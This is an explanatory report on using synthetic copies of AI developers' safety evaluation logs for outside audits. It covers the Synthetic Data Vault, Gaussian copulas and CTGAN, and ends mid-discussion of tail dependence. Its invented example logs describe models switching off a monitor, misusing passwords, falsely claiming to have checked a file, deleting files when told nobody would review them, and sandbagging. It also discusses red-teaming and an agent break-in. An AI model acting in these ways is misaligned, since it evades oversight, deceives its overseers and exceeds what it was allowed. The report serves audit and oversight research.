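# Synthetic copies of proprietary AI safety evaluation data: what outside auditors can replicate and which rare failures are lost

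## What is in a safety evaluation dataset, and why is it kept from outside auditors?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or could do, something harmful. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a model, and they monitor the model once the public is using it. Testing and monitoring produce a large body of records, made up of prompts, replies, scores and notes on what went wrong. Companies usually publish a summary with each major release but keep most of the records internal.

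Keeping these data private is a problem for auditors, the outside people or bodies that check a developer's safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a proper audit needs "deep, secure access to non-public information", and observe that most outside assessments today rest on public information and public products. One proposed workaround is to publish a synthetic copy. The developer fits a statistical model (the generator) to the real records (the original data), samples artificial records from it, and releases those instead. The auditor analyses the copy, hoping to reach the conclusions that the original data would have supported. How well this could work depends on what the original data contain and which part of them the auditor cares about.

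### An example log

Suppose that a developer keeps a log of 100,000 runs of one model, where a run is a single piece of work from the first prompt to the last reply. The log is invented, and tidier than any real one. Each run has a row with five columns, and four of the rows look like this:

| Run | Task | Tools | Prompt type | Score | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00,017 | Virology problem | None | Test item | 62 | None |
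| 20,418 | Chemistry question | None | Attack | 74 | Harmful help |
| 48,210 | Customer refund | Email, company files | User request | 88 | None |
| 73,306 | Repair of a faulty program | Command line | User request | 91 | Monitor switched off |

The score is an automatic grader's rating, from 0 to 100, of how fully the model did what the prompt asked. A high score is therefore good when the prompt asks for a refund but bad when it asks for help making a nerve agent. The mean over all runs is 71.

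Each row has a corresponding transcript, the full record of the run, which includes the prompts, replies, tool calls and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The row for run 73,306 takes up one line, while its transcript might fill forty pages. A reader could learn only from the transcript that the model repaired the program as asked but also switched off the software that was recording its actions.

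Of the 100,000 runs, 20,000 are test items, 10,000 are attacks and 70,000 are user requests. The failure column is marked "none" for 99,000 of them. In 940 runs the model gave harmful help, in 59 it used passwords without permission, and in one it switched off the monitor. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the failure that would worry a safety team most occurred only once. A rare failure is a harmful behaviour that appears in so few records.

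### Tests, attacks and ordinary use

The log pools three kinds of record which differ in how they come about and in what a number drawn from them means.

The test items come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer wants to know the most the model can do. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes giving versions of its models with and without safety measures to outside testers in biology and cybersecurity, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. A low score can still mislead, because the model may have declined to answer, or it may have underperformed on purpose because it detected a test (which researchers call sandbagging). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for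 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the model's written reasoning, which appears in the transcript but not in the score, can help an evaluator tell these cases from a real lack of ability.

The attacks come from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. A red-teamer who fails rewords the request and tries again, so the records reflect the red-teamer's persistence and are not a representative sample of attacks. In the example, 900 of the 10,000 attacks obtained harmful help. This 9% is not the chance that a malicious stranger would succeed, since a stranger may know fewer tricks, or better ones.

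The user requests come from monitoring after release. They are the closest to real use, but their labels are the least reliable because nobody wrote down in advance what a good or bad reply would be. The developer may also hold only some of them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information about how a model was built and tested, which the developer holds, and information about its real use, which the businesses that deploy it hold. They add that often nobody collects the information about real use at all. A copy of the developer's log could not supply that missing information.

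### Reasons for secrecy

Privacy is the clearest reason to withhold the 70,000 user requests. People write to chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' business, and deleting names does little to protect them when the other details identify them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists personal information and trade secrets among the things companies fear exposing when they open a model to auditors.

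Evaluation data can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to its words can work out details of its size and design, and that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The model's replies have commercial value too, because a rival can train its own model on them. OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, excerpts of which the company published in 2025, treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential information, including material that testers create by using those models. A tester may therefore need OpenAI's written approval to publish a transcript even if the tester wrote the prompt.

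Some of the content is dangerous in itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), advises evaluators not to publish question-and-answer sets on weapons or cyberattacks, or the details of successful attacks, which others could use to repeat them. In the example log, this applies to the transcripts of the 900 successful attacks and many of the test items.

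The remaining reason is that a test loses its value once it is public. Developers train models on text gathered from the internet, and a model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorized answers, a problem evaluators call contamination. ISED Canada recommends holding back part of every test set, and probably a large part, because a developer could use the published items to generate similar training material. A synthetic copy that resembles the test items closely enough to be useful may therefore also spoil the test.

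Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than exists, accept that companies have legitimate grounds to keep many such details confidential. Companies can withhold what users wrote to protect privacy, successful attacks because they are hazardous, and the wording of test items to prevent contamination. None of these grounds gives them much reason to hide that the model misused passwords in 59 runs. They may also want to protect their reputations, since Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from worrying behaviour becoming public among the risks of wider access. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a detail is being withheld on legitimate grounds. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said that what they regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what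 an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

### What an auditor might want to do

An auditor who doubts the figure of 59 could ask for the same records and repeat the developer's calculation, which is called reanalysis. This catches arithmetic errors and runs that someone dropped without saying so. If the auditor can also read the transcripts, it catches labels that were too generous. It cannot show whether the developer chose sensible tasks.

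Replication means testing the same claim again with new runs or new data. ISED Canada lists replication, "where feasible", as one purpose of good reporting. It asks evaluators to state the model version, its settings and the standing instructions it received, so that others can reproduce the conditions. The auditor also needs access to the same model. Charnock and colleagues stress that this access should last after the developer has replaced the model, which may happen within weeks for a fast-moving product.

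Rare failures take many runs to replicate. If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a failure with a true rate of one in 100,000, a fresh set of 100,000 runs has a 63% chance of containing it. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs about 300,000 runs. An auditor who repeats all 100,000 runs and never sees the monitor switched off has therefore not contradicted the developer. The developer's single case is also weak evidence about the rate. By the usual 95% interval, one occurrence in 100,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in four million to one in 18,000.

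Outside groups sometimes cannot replicate an evaluation for practical reasons. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It judged that few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it showed assessors its methods and a selection of its runs and asked for criticism, some of which changed the final procedure. Developers can also check outsiders' findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic then tried to reproduce.

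Third, an auditor might want to look for failures that the developer has missed. A labelled failure is one that the developer has already named and marked in its own column of the data, like the 59 runs with misused passwords. An unlabelled failure is present in the transcripts, but nobody has yet named or marked it. Suppose that in 12 of the user requests the model told the customer that it had checked the company's refund policy, but it never opened the file. One of these, run 48,210, has the label "none" and a good score of 88, so the developer counts it among the 99,000 clean runs. No calculation on the five columns will find the 12 runs, so a person or a program has to look for them in the transcripts.

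Of these three jobs, a synthetic copy might serve for reanalysis, since it stands in for the records the developer used to calculate its results. It cannot serve for replication, because its rows come from the generator and not from the AI model under test. A copy with a million rows holds no more evidence about that model than the 100,000 original runs did. Auditors can use the copy to find an unlabelled failure only if the generator happened to preserve a pattern that nobody had specified.

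### What auditors can obtain in late 2026

Few laws give an auditor a right to any of this. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois was the only American state that had made audits of AI developers compulsory as of October 2026. California set up a scheme for officially designated verification organisations in September 2026, but developers don't have to hire one, and Connecticut has a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment of the largest developers every six months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's commentary, confirms that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires independent audits.

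The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Starting in January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises, and may forbid it to take notes, make copies or remove anything. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a version, which it may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

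The auditor must establish whether the developer complied with the Act, chiefly the duty to write a safety framework and follow it. The report's required contents do not include a repeat of any test. An auditor could still argue for access to the underlying records, because the section of the Act that it audits also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and such statements are hard to check without the data behind them. It is unclear how successful that argument will be, as the first audits are more than a year away.

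The Act's incident-reporting rules might not reveal the rarest failure in the example log either. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a reportable incident only if the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. California's rule is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues observe that it did not require OpenAI to report its agents' 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; the company could also redact non-public information from the one outside investigation that followed.

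In Europe, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely because the code does not define "appropriate."

Developers' published safety policies promise little outside replication of their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties replicate tests of a model's capabilities, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and both companies kept the decision to themselves. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on the replication of safeguard tests. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which are the commitments most relevant to unlabelled failures. No company named a measurable standard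 for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, so an auditor who obtained the red-team records would have no promised figure to compare them with. These scores describe written commitments as of 2025. Companies have often revised such policies, and may do more or less in practice than they promise.

All twelve scored zero on a promise to let outsiders report their findings without interference, and in the autumn of 2026 this became a public dispute. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. In October Reuters reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company,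 would take secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened in some of its negotiations. According to the same article, Anthropic answered that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve the reports of new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may say when the cuts were large.

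Even on the most generous reading of those replies, the public receives an evaluator's conclusions and must trust the data without seeing it. A second auditor who wanted to check the first one's work would still need access to that data.

### Synthetic data

Official statisticians faced a similar problem decades ago. A census bureau promises to keep people's answers confidential, but outside researchers want to analyse them. In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed in the *Journal of Official Statistics* that an agency need not release any real person's record. It could fit a model to its survey, use the model to fill in answers for the people it had not surveyed, and publish samples from these completed populations. It would publish several samples so that researchers could see how much their results varied and allow for the extra uncertainty. In the same journal that year, Roderick Little discussed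 a more modest approach, in which the agency would release the real records, replacing only the values that are sensitive or would identify someone.

Statisticians now call the products of these two methods fully synthetic and partly synthetic data. A fully synthetic copy of the example log would consist of invented runs from top to bottom. A partly synthetic one might keep the real failure labels and replace the transcripts. (Among AI developers "synthetic data" more often means text that one model writes in order to train another, which is a separate matter.)

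Three statistical terms describe what a copy may or may not preserve. A marginal is the distribution of one column alone. For the failure column, it is the four counts of 99,000, 940, 59 and 1. A moment is a summary such as the mean score of 71, the variance of the scores, or the correlation between two columns, for instance between a run's score and whether the model had a command line. The tail is the part of a distribution that contains its extreme and rare values. Here it includes the one run with the monitor switched off and, in practice, the 59 with misused passwords. Safety auditors are mostly interested in the tail, whereas the agencies for which Rubin and Little wrote chiefly wanted outsiders to get the right answers about whole populations, such as average income by region or the link between schooling and pay.

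Tools for making such copies are easy to obtain. The Synthetic Data Vault, for example, is a free software library. ISED Canada suggests a related approach, in which evaluators who cannot release a hazardous test set might share a description of how they built it, with "possibly synthetic examples". An outsider could not recompute a failure rate from a few illustrative examples, however, and as of December 2026 no AI developer appears to have released a synthetic copy of its safety results for audit. Evidence on what such copies keep and lose therefore has to come from other fields, mainly official statistics and medicine, where researchers have been able to compare the copies with the originals.

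## How does the Synthetic Data Vault make a copy of a dataset?

The Synthetic Data Vault (SDV) is a Python library that fits a generator to a table of real records and then samples as many artificial rows as the user wants. *The Synthetic Data Vault* (Patki, 2016), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the first version. The company DataCebo, created in 2020, now develops the library and released version 2.0.0 in October 2026. Patki wanted to let programmers test software on realistic data and let companies hire freelance data scientists without showing them customer records. Like an auditor, a freelancer would work on the copy but need results that hold for the original data.

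The user first declares whether each column contains numbers, categories, dates, identifiers or text. The 2016 system does not model text and fills text columns at random. A copy of the example log would therefore have meaningful values in its five columns and nonsense in place of the transcripts.

### The Gaussian copula method

SDV's documentation recommends starting with a generator that uses a Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that joins the distributions of individual variables into one joint distribution. The generator first models each column separately, then models how the columns vary together.

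It works only on numbers, so the library has to convert categories first. Patki's version sorts a column's categories from the most to the least common. It gives each one a slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as that category's share of the rows. The failure column of the example log produces these slices:

| Failure label | Runs | Slice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99,000 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Harmful help | 940 | 0.99 to 0.9994 |
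| Passwords used without permission | 59 | 0.9994 to 0.99999 |
| Monitor switched off | 1 | 0.99999 to 1 |

Each run receives a random number from its label's slice, usually near the middle. If a column has gaps, the library fills them with values from other rows and adds a yes/no column that records where the gaps were, because a gap can be informative. For instance, a run might lack later entries because the AI being tested switched off its monitor.

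The library then fits a marginal, a smooth curve with a few adjustable parameters, to each column. Patki's version used either a flat curve or a truncated bell curve, whichever fitted better. The *GaussianCopulaSynthesizer* page of SDV's current manual lists the default as the beta distribution, which can take many shapes. The fitted curve gives a function *F*(*x*), the share of runs with a value of *x* or less. For a column of categories, Patki's version instead stores the share of runs in each category.

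Next, the library replaces every value by a normal score, which is the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1):

*z* = Φ⁻¹(*F*(*x*))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If a score of 88 is at the 90th percentile of the log, its normal score is Φ⁻¹(0.90), or about 1.28. The middle of the slice for "monitor switched off" is 0.999995, which gives a normal score of about 4.4.

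With all the columns on the same scale, the library estimates how each pair varies together. For columns *j* and *k* and *n* runs, the correlation is

*r*ⱼₖ = (1/*n*) × the sum over all runs *i* of *z*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢₖ

The generator for the example log consists of five marginals, one for each column, and a correlation matrix, Σ, with ten distinct correlations, one for each pair of columns. The library can now generate synthetic rows without using the original ones.

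To make a new row, the library draws five independent random numbers from the standard bell curve and mixes them so that they have the right correlations. It does this with a matrix *L* chosen so that *LL*ᵀ = Σ. For just two columns with a correlation of *r*, the calculation is

*u*₁ = *v*₁ and *u*₂ = *r* × *v*₁ + √(1 − *r*²) × *v*₂

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the independent draws. Take the score as the first column and the failure label as the second, with a correlation of 0.3. If the draws are 1.28 and 2.5, then *u*₁ is 1.28 and *u*₂ is about 2.77.

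Finally, the library reverses the transformation with *x* = *F*⁻¹(Φ(*u*)). The first number becomes a score of 88, and the second becomes 0.9972, which lies in the slice for harmful help. The new row therefore describes a run that scored 88 and gave harmful help, even if the original log contains no such run. By default, the library keeps numerical values within the range of the real data, so no score in the copy can exceed the highest score in the log.

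Ten correlations leave out much of the detail in 100,000 runs. Suppose that harmful help happens mostly in conversations without tools, while password misuse happens only in runs with a command line. The generator has a single correlation between the failure column and the tools column, and the 940 cases of harmful help influence it far more than the 59 cases of password misuse. The copy may then show password misuse in runs without tools, where it could not have happened.

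Patki saw errors of this kind when a software consulting firm tried the system on personnel records for 1,818 employees, stored in ten linked tables. About 5% of the synthetic rows broke a logical rule. Some review periods ended before they began, and some reviews had a final summary but lacked the feedback that must come before it. The generator had modeled these rules as strong correlations, which allow exceptions. Users of the current library can add such rules as constraints, but only if they know them.

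### Linked tables

A developer would probably keep its records in several tables. It might have one for tasks, one for the runs of each task, and one for the steps within each run, such as tool calls. Database designers call the tasks table the parent of the runs table, which is in turn the parent of the steps table. The main invention in Patki's thesis was a way to copy such a structure by passing summaries from each table to its parent.

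Suppose run 73,306 has 40 steps: 24 file edits, 15 tests, and one command that stops the monitor. The system fits a small Gaussian copula to only the 40 rows for those steps. It then adds columns to the run's row in the runs table for the share of each kind of step (60%, 37.5% and 2.5%), the correlations between the columns of the steps table, and the number of steps. It does the same for every run. The runs table now describes both the runs and their steps, and the system summarises that table in turn for each task.

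Sampling goes in the opposite direction. The system creates an artificial task, then uses the task's extra columns to determine how many runs to create and what they should look like. After creating the runs, it uses each run's extra columns to create the steps. Finally, it deletes the extra columns so that the copy has the same layout as the original.

In Patki's worked example, a sports database, the table of teams has one modelled column of its own and gains 29 more from the players and matches linked to it. Those 30 columns form 435 pairs, and the Synthetic Data Vault has to estimate a correlation for each pair from only as many rows as there are teams.

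The system draws each step separately, so the copy loses the order of the steps except where a column such as a timestamp correlates with the others. An auditor could not rely on the copy to learn whether the model switched off the monitor before or after it repaired the program. The 2016 system also cannot represent a table whose rows refer to other rows in the same table. In the consulting firm's data, supervisors were also employees, and the copy failed to reproduce who supervised whom. A log in which one AI agent starts runs of other agents would have the same structure.

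### CTGAN and CopulaGAN

The library also includes neural network generators. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, CTGAN, which adapts a generative adversarial network (GAN) to tables. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The first turns random numbers into artificial rows, and the second, the critic, measures how those rows differ from real ones. Each round of training adjusts the first network to shrink that difference.

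An ordinary GAN tends to drop uncommon categories, because leaving one out changes the overall distribution so little that the critic barely detects it. In the datasets that Xu and colleagues used, 636 of the 1,048 category columns had one category that filled more than 90% of the rows, leaving the others rare. The failure column of the example log is even more imbalanced, with "none" in 99% of its rows.

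CTGAN deals with this by showing the networks more of the uncommon categories. At each training step it picks one category column at random, then picks one category from that column with a probability proportional to the logarithm of its count. It compares real rows from that category with artificial ones, and penalises the first network if its row belongs to a different category. The example log has four category columns, so CTGAN picks the failure column a quarter of the time. In that column, "none" appears 99,000 times, harmful help 940 times and password misuse 59 times, so their chances of being picked are 51%, 31% and 18%. CTGAN therefore picks password misuse in about 4.5% of the training steps, although only 0.059% of the runs have that label.

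Within the column, the paper's formula gives the single run with the monitor switched off no chance of being picked, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Adding one to every count, a common fix, would raise that chance to about 3%. The network would then train repeatedly on the same run, with no other example to show which of its details belong to the failure and which are accidental.

CTGAN uses these altered proportions only in training. It uses the real frequencies to produce the copy, so the copy does not overstate how often the model misbehaves. SDV's *CTGANSynthesizer* uses the logarithmic sampling by default.

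Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the sampling by switching it off. They trained fraud detectors on synthetic copies of credit-card records and tested them on real transactions. Without the sampling, the detectors correctly identified no fraud (an F1 score of 0%). This is good evidence that the technique helps with a labelled failure that has its own category and a fair number of examples. However, CTGAN picks one category in one column at a time, so the sampling doesn't specifically help with a rare combination of common values, such as an attack that uses company files in a refund task.

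Predictors also performed worse when trained on the copies. Across the real datasets with a classification task, predictors trained on the original data had an average F1 score of 0.743, compared with 0.469 for those trained on CTGAN's copies. The average was 0.519 for copies made by TVAE, another neural generator in the same paper and now in the library.

Like the Gaussian copula method, CopulaGAN fits a marginal distribution to each column and converts the values to normal scores, according to SDV's *CopulaGANSynthesizer*. It then trains CTGAN on the converted table, so a neural network replaces the correlation matrix.

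### Requesting rows that meet a condition

A user can also ask for rows with particular values, for example 1,000 runs in which the model switched off the monitor. SDV's *Single Table Conditional Sampling* describes this feature. The feature requires the fitted generator, so an auditor who has only the published copy cannot use it. The developer would have to release the generator too or generate the requested rows for the auditor.

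With the Gaussian copula, the library can calculate the requested rows directly. It fixes the known normal score and adjusts the distribution of the others. With two columns, if the failure label has a normal score of *z* and its correlation with the score column is *r*, the score column's normal score follows a bell curve with mean *r* × *z* and variance 1 − *r*². For the switched-off monitor, *z* is 4.4. With a correlation of 0.3, the mean is about 1.3, so a typical requested run would score at around the 91st percentile of the log. The auditor would receive 1,000 detailed examples of a failure that the developer observed once, with scores based on the correlation across all 100,000 runs, to which the one real case contributes almost nothing.

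CTGAN, TVAE and CopulaGAN instead generate rows freely and discard those that don't match the requested values. If a label appears in one row in 100,000, the library must generate about 100,000 rows for each one it keeps, and according to the manual, a request for very rare values may fail. For linked tables, only two of SDV's generators support conditional sampling.

### The 2016 experiment

Patki wanted to know whether data scientists could work as well with a copy as with the original data. She chose five public datasets, each with something to predict:

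- how quickly a chemical breaks down in water
- whether a chemical causes genetic mutations
- in which country a user of Airbnb, the lodging site, will book
- a German drugstore's daily sales
- how severe a telephone network's outage will be

The participants had some experience with data analysis. Their job was to write features, which are calculations that turn raw tables into useful inputs for a predictor, such as the number of atoms in a molecule.

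Each dataset came in four versions. One was the original, one was a normal SDV copy, and two were copies that Patki had deliberately damaged. She halved the correlations in one and linked the tables at random in the other. The versions rotated among four groups of participants, who didn't know which version they had. Patki then trained predictors with each participant's features and tested them on real data that she had held back. For datasets from the competition website Kaggle, she used the site's own test instead.

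The thesis reports early results from 15 people on three of the datasets. Patki found no significant difference on any of the three between people who had the original and people who had a copy. For those with copies, the accuracy they saw while working also predicted the accuracy of the same features on the original data well, with a squared correlation of 0.69.

MIT News' *Artificial data give the same results as real data* gives the later totals of 39 freelancers and 15 tests, and reports no significant difference in 11 of the tests. The results table in the conference paper it describes shows no significant difference in only 7.

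The experiment supports the limited claim that someone can often use a copy to find out which inputs help to predict a common outcome. It is weak evidence that a copy is as good as the original, because a comparison of small groups can easily fail to detect a real difference. The early analysis also pooled the normal copies with the two damaged kinds and still found no difference, which suggests that the test was not very sensitive to what a copy loses.

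The experiment also did not test rare events. A predictor's average accuracy depends almost entirely on common cases. In the example log, a predictor that always answers "none" is right 99% of the time and finds no failures. The Airbnb data had a single class, "other", for every destination outside ten popular countries. Participants were told which column to predict, whereas an auditor looking for an unlabelled failure has no such column.

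One participant noticed that some Airbnb users in a synthetic copy had impossible ages. The original data had the same flaw, with a highest age of 2004, and SDV had preserved the column's range, errors included. An auditor might likewise spot an absurd value in a single column of a copy, if the developer had not removed it first.

### What "moment-preserving" means

A generator preserves a moment, such as a mean or a correlation, by design if its fitting procedure ties that moment to its value in the original data. Copies then match the original apart from sampling noise. If the procedure doesn't fix the value, the moment is preserved only by luck, when the real data happen to follow the pattern that the generator assumes.

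By this definition, the Gaussian copula generator preserves less than its reputation for matching averages suggests. It matches the mean and variance of the score only as closely as the fitted curve allows. It matches correlations between normal scores, which can differ from correlations between the raw values. CTGAN is trained to approximate the whole joint distribution rather than a list of summary statistics, so it does not guarantee a match on any particular statistic. The same is true of CopulaGAN, although its fitted marginals give it a better starting point.

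| Summary of the example log | Gaussian copula (2016 version) | CTGAN and CopulaGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs with each failure label | By design, on average | Training aims at it |
| Mean and variance of the score | By design, if the curve fits well | Training aims at it |
| Correlation of two columns | By design, between normal scores | Training aims at it |
| Mean score of the 59 password runs | By luck | Possible, with few examples to train on |
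| Frequency of a combination of three columns | By luck | Possible if the combination is common |

A particular copy can fail to reproduce even a summary statistic that the generator is designed to preserve. Copies contain an average of one run with the monitor switched off per 100,000 rows, but about 37% of copies of that size would contain none. The Gaussian copula also tends to understate how often extreme values occur together in different columns.

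### Quality scores

The library can compare a copy with the original and print a quality report. In DataCebo's demonstration, which uses a table of hotel guests, the copy scores 89.1% for column shapes, averaged over nine columns, and 88.3% for column pair trends, averaged over the 36 possible pairs. The overall score is the mean of the two, 88.7%.

SDMetrics, the companion library that has long supplied these measures, scores a column of categories by adding up the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares of each category, halving the total and subtracting it from 1. For a column of numbers, it subtracts the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions from 1. For a pair of columns, it compares correlations if both are numerical, and otherwise compares the shares of each combination of values.

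If a copy of the example log relabeled all 59 password runs and the one run with the monitor switched off as "none", the share of "none" would rise by 0.0006 and the other shares would fall by the same total, so the failure column would still score 99.94%. The demonstration copy of the hotel data lost about eleven points through ordinary inaccuracy, almost 200 times the 0.06 points this column would lose by dropping the two most worrying kinds of failure in the log.

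Category coverage, a separate measure in SDMetrics, would reveal this omission. It is the share of a column's real categories that appear at least once in the copy. The relabelled failure column keeps two of its four categories and scores 50%. An auditor should ask specifically for the failure column's coverage, because the overall quality score does not include it.

However, coverage is calculated for one column at a time. Suppose the 59 password runs all took place during program repairs with a command line, but the copy spreads its 59 password runs over chemistry questions and customer refunds. Coverage is still 100% because every label is present, and the pair scores fall by at most 0.06 of a point because only 59 runs in 100,000 are in the wrong place. None of these scores measures combinations of three columns, such as password misuse in a program repair with a command line. The 12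 runs in which the model falsely said it had checked the refund policy cannot affect any of the scores, because they are labeled "none" in the failure column.

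## Why do rare failures drop out of a copy that matches the averages?

A synthetic copy can misrepresent a rare failure in three ways. It can get the rate wrong, so that password misuse appears in 5 runs per 100,000 instead of 59. It can lose the context, so that the failure appears at the right rate but in the wrong kind of run. Or it can omit that kind of failure altogether, which happens easily when nobody has labelled it.

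A synthetic copy can preserve the rate of a labelled failure more easily than its context or any unlabelled failures. The label has its own column, so a generator that matches the distribution of each column reproduces the count of every label, apart from sampling noise. The developer could also publish those counts without making a copy. The loss of context and unlabelled failures matters most, because an auditor would want a copy to learn when the model misbehaves, or whether it misbehaves in ways the developer has missed.

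### A failure in the wrong place

Another invented log of 100,000 runs has a column that shows whether the model was told that nobody would review its work. It was told this in only 200 runs. The model deleted files without permission in 20 of those runs and in no others. The failure rate is 0.02% over the whole log but 500 times higher, at 10%, in those 200 runs.

If the copy treats the two columns as independent, a run with the setting has the same 0.02% chance of failure as any other run. A copy of 100,000 rows would contain about 200 rows with the setting and about 20 failures. But it would contain an average of only 200 × 0.0002, or 0.04, rows with both, so 24 out of 25 copies would have none. The failures would appear in runs without the setting, and an auditor might conclude that the model occasionally deletes files for no reason.

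SDV's Gaussian copula method estimates a correlation for each pair of columns, but here it would be close to zero. After the library converts the categories to normal scores, a failed run scores about 3.7 on the failure column, and a run with the setting scores about 3.1 on the setting column. Only 20 runs have both high scores. They add 20 × 3.7 × 3.1 / 100,000, or about 0.002, to the correlation, and the remaining runs add almost nothing on average. With a correlation that weak, the failure rate within the setting stays at about 0.02% in the copy. The correlation between the raw yes/no values is 0.32, so a method that fitted the pair's counts directly would preserve the link between the setting and the failures.

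### Three columns that match in pairs

Fitting every pair directly would still not be enough. Suppose that a log has three yes/no columns: whether the model had a command line, whether the prompt said that nobody would review the work, and whether the task conflicted with the model's standing instructions. The auditor worries about runs in which all three are true. Here are two possible datasets:

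| Command line | No review | Conflict | Share of rows in dataset A | Share of rows in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 25% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 25% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | No | 0% | 25% |

In both datasets, each column is "yes" half the time. Any two columns show all four combinations equally often, so every correlation is zero. Yet the dangerous combination makes up a quarter of dataset A and never occurs in dataset B. A Gaussian copula generator would fit the same model to either one and would put each of the eight combinations in 12.5% of its rows. SDV's quality report, which scores single columns and pairs, would score dataset B as a perfect copy of dataset A.

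The distribution of each column and the correlations between columns do not determine the joint distribution. *Introduction to Copulas*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides by Haugh, lists the belief that they do among the fallacies of correlation. *Modeling dependence with copulas*, by Pappadà, gives an example with two columns that each follow a standard bell curve and have zero correlation. In one version, the columns are independent. In the other, a coin toss decides whether the second value equals the first or its negative. Both values exceed 3 in about one row in 550,000 in the independent version and about one row in 1,500 in the coin-toss version.

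Real logs rarely cancel out as exactly as these examples do. But a rare failure can be lost even without exact cancellation, because it has so little effect on the summaries. Twelve runs in 100,000 can change the share of any pair of values by at most 0.012 percentage points.

### Extreme values in one column

Some failures show up as extreme values in the cost of a run, its length or the number of commands the model issued. If the mean number of commands is 40 and the standard deviation is 20, a run with 140 commands lies five standard deviations above the mean.

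A copy that matches the mean and the variance may say almost nothing about how many such runs there are. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(*X* ≥ μ + *k*σ) ≤ 1/(1 + *k*²)

With *k* = 5, the share can be anything from zero to 1/26, or about 3.8%. A log of 100,000 runs would reach this limit if 96,154 runs issued 36 commands each and 3,846 runaway runs issued 140 each, giving a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. For a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the share is about 3 in 10 million, so a copy of 100,000 rows drawn from it would match the log's mean and standard deviation but almost certainly have no runs with 140 or more commands.

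Matching more moments narrows the range but does not eliminate it. If the fourth moment, which is sensitive to extreme values, also matches the bell curve's, the share can still be as high as 0.35%, or 12,000 times the bell curve's share.

A simple alternative for a single column is to use the observed distribution instead of a fitted curve. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026), a study of basketball players' points, rebounds and assists, does this and so keeps the observed tail of each statistic. The drawback is that the copy then contains real extreme values, which may identify the run or the customer they came from.

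### Extreme values that occur together

Even when every column has the right tail, the copy can still get wrong how often the extremes coincide. An auditor might want to know how often a run has both an unusually large number of commands and an unusually high suspicion score from the developer's monitor. Statisticians measure this with the coefficient of upper tail dependence:

λ = lim P(*X*₂ > *F*₂⁻¹(*u*) | *X*₁ > *F*₁⁻¹(*u*)) as *u* approaches 1

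Some share of the runs in the top 1% of one column are also in the top 1% of the other. The coefficient λ is the value this share approaches as both cutoffs tighten from 1% to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on.

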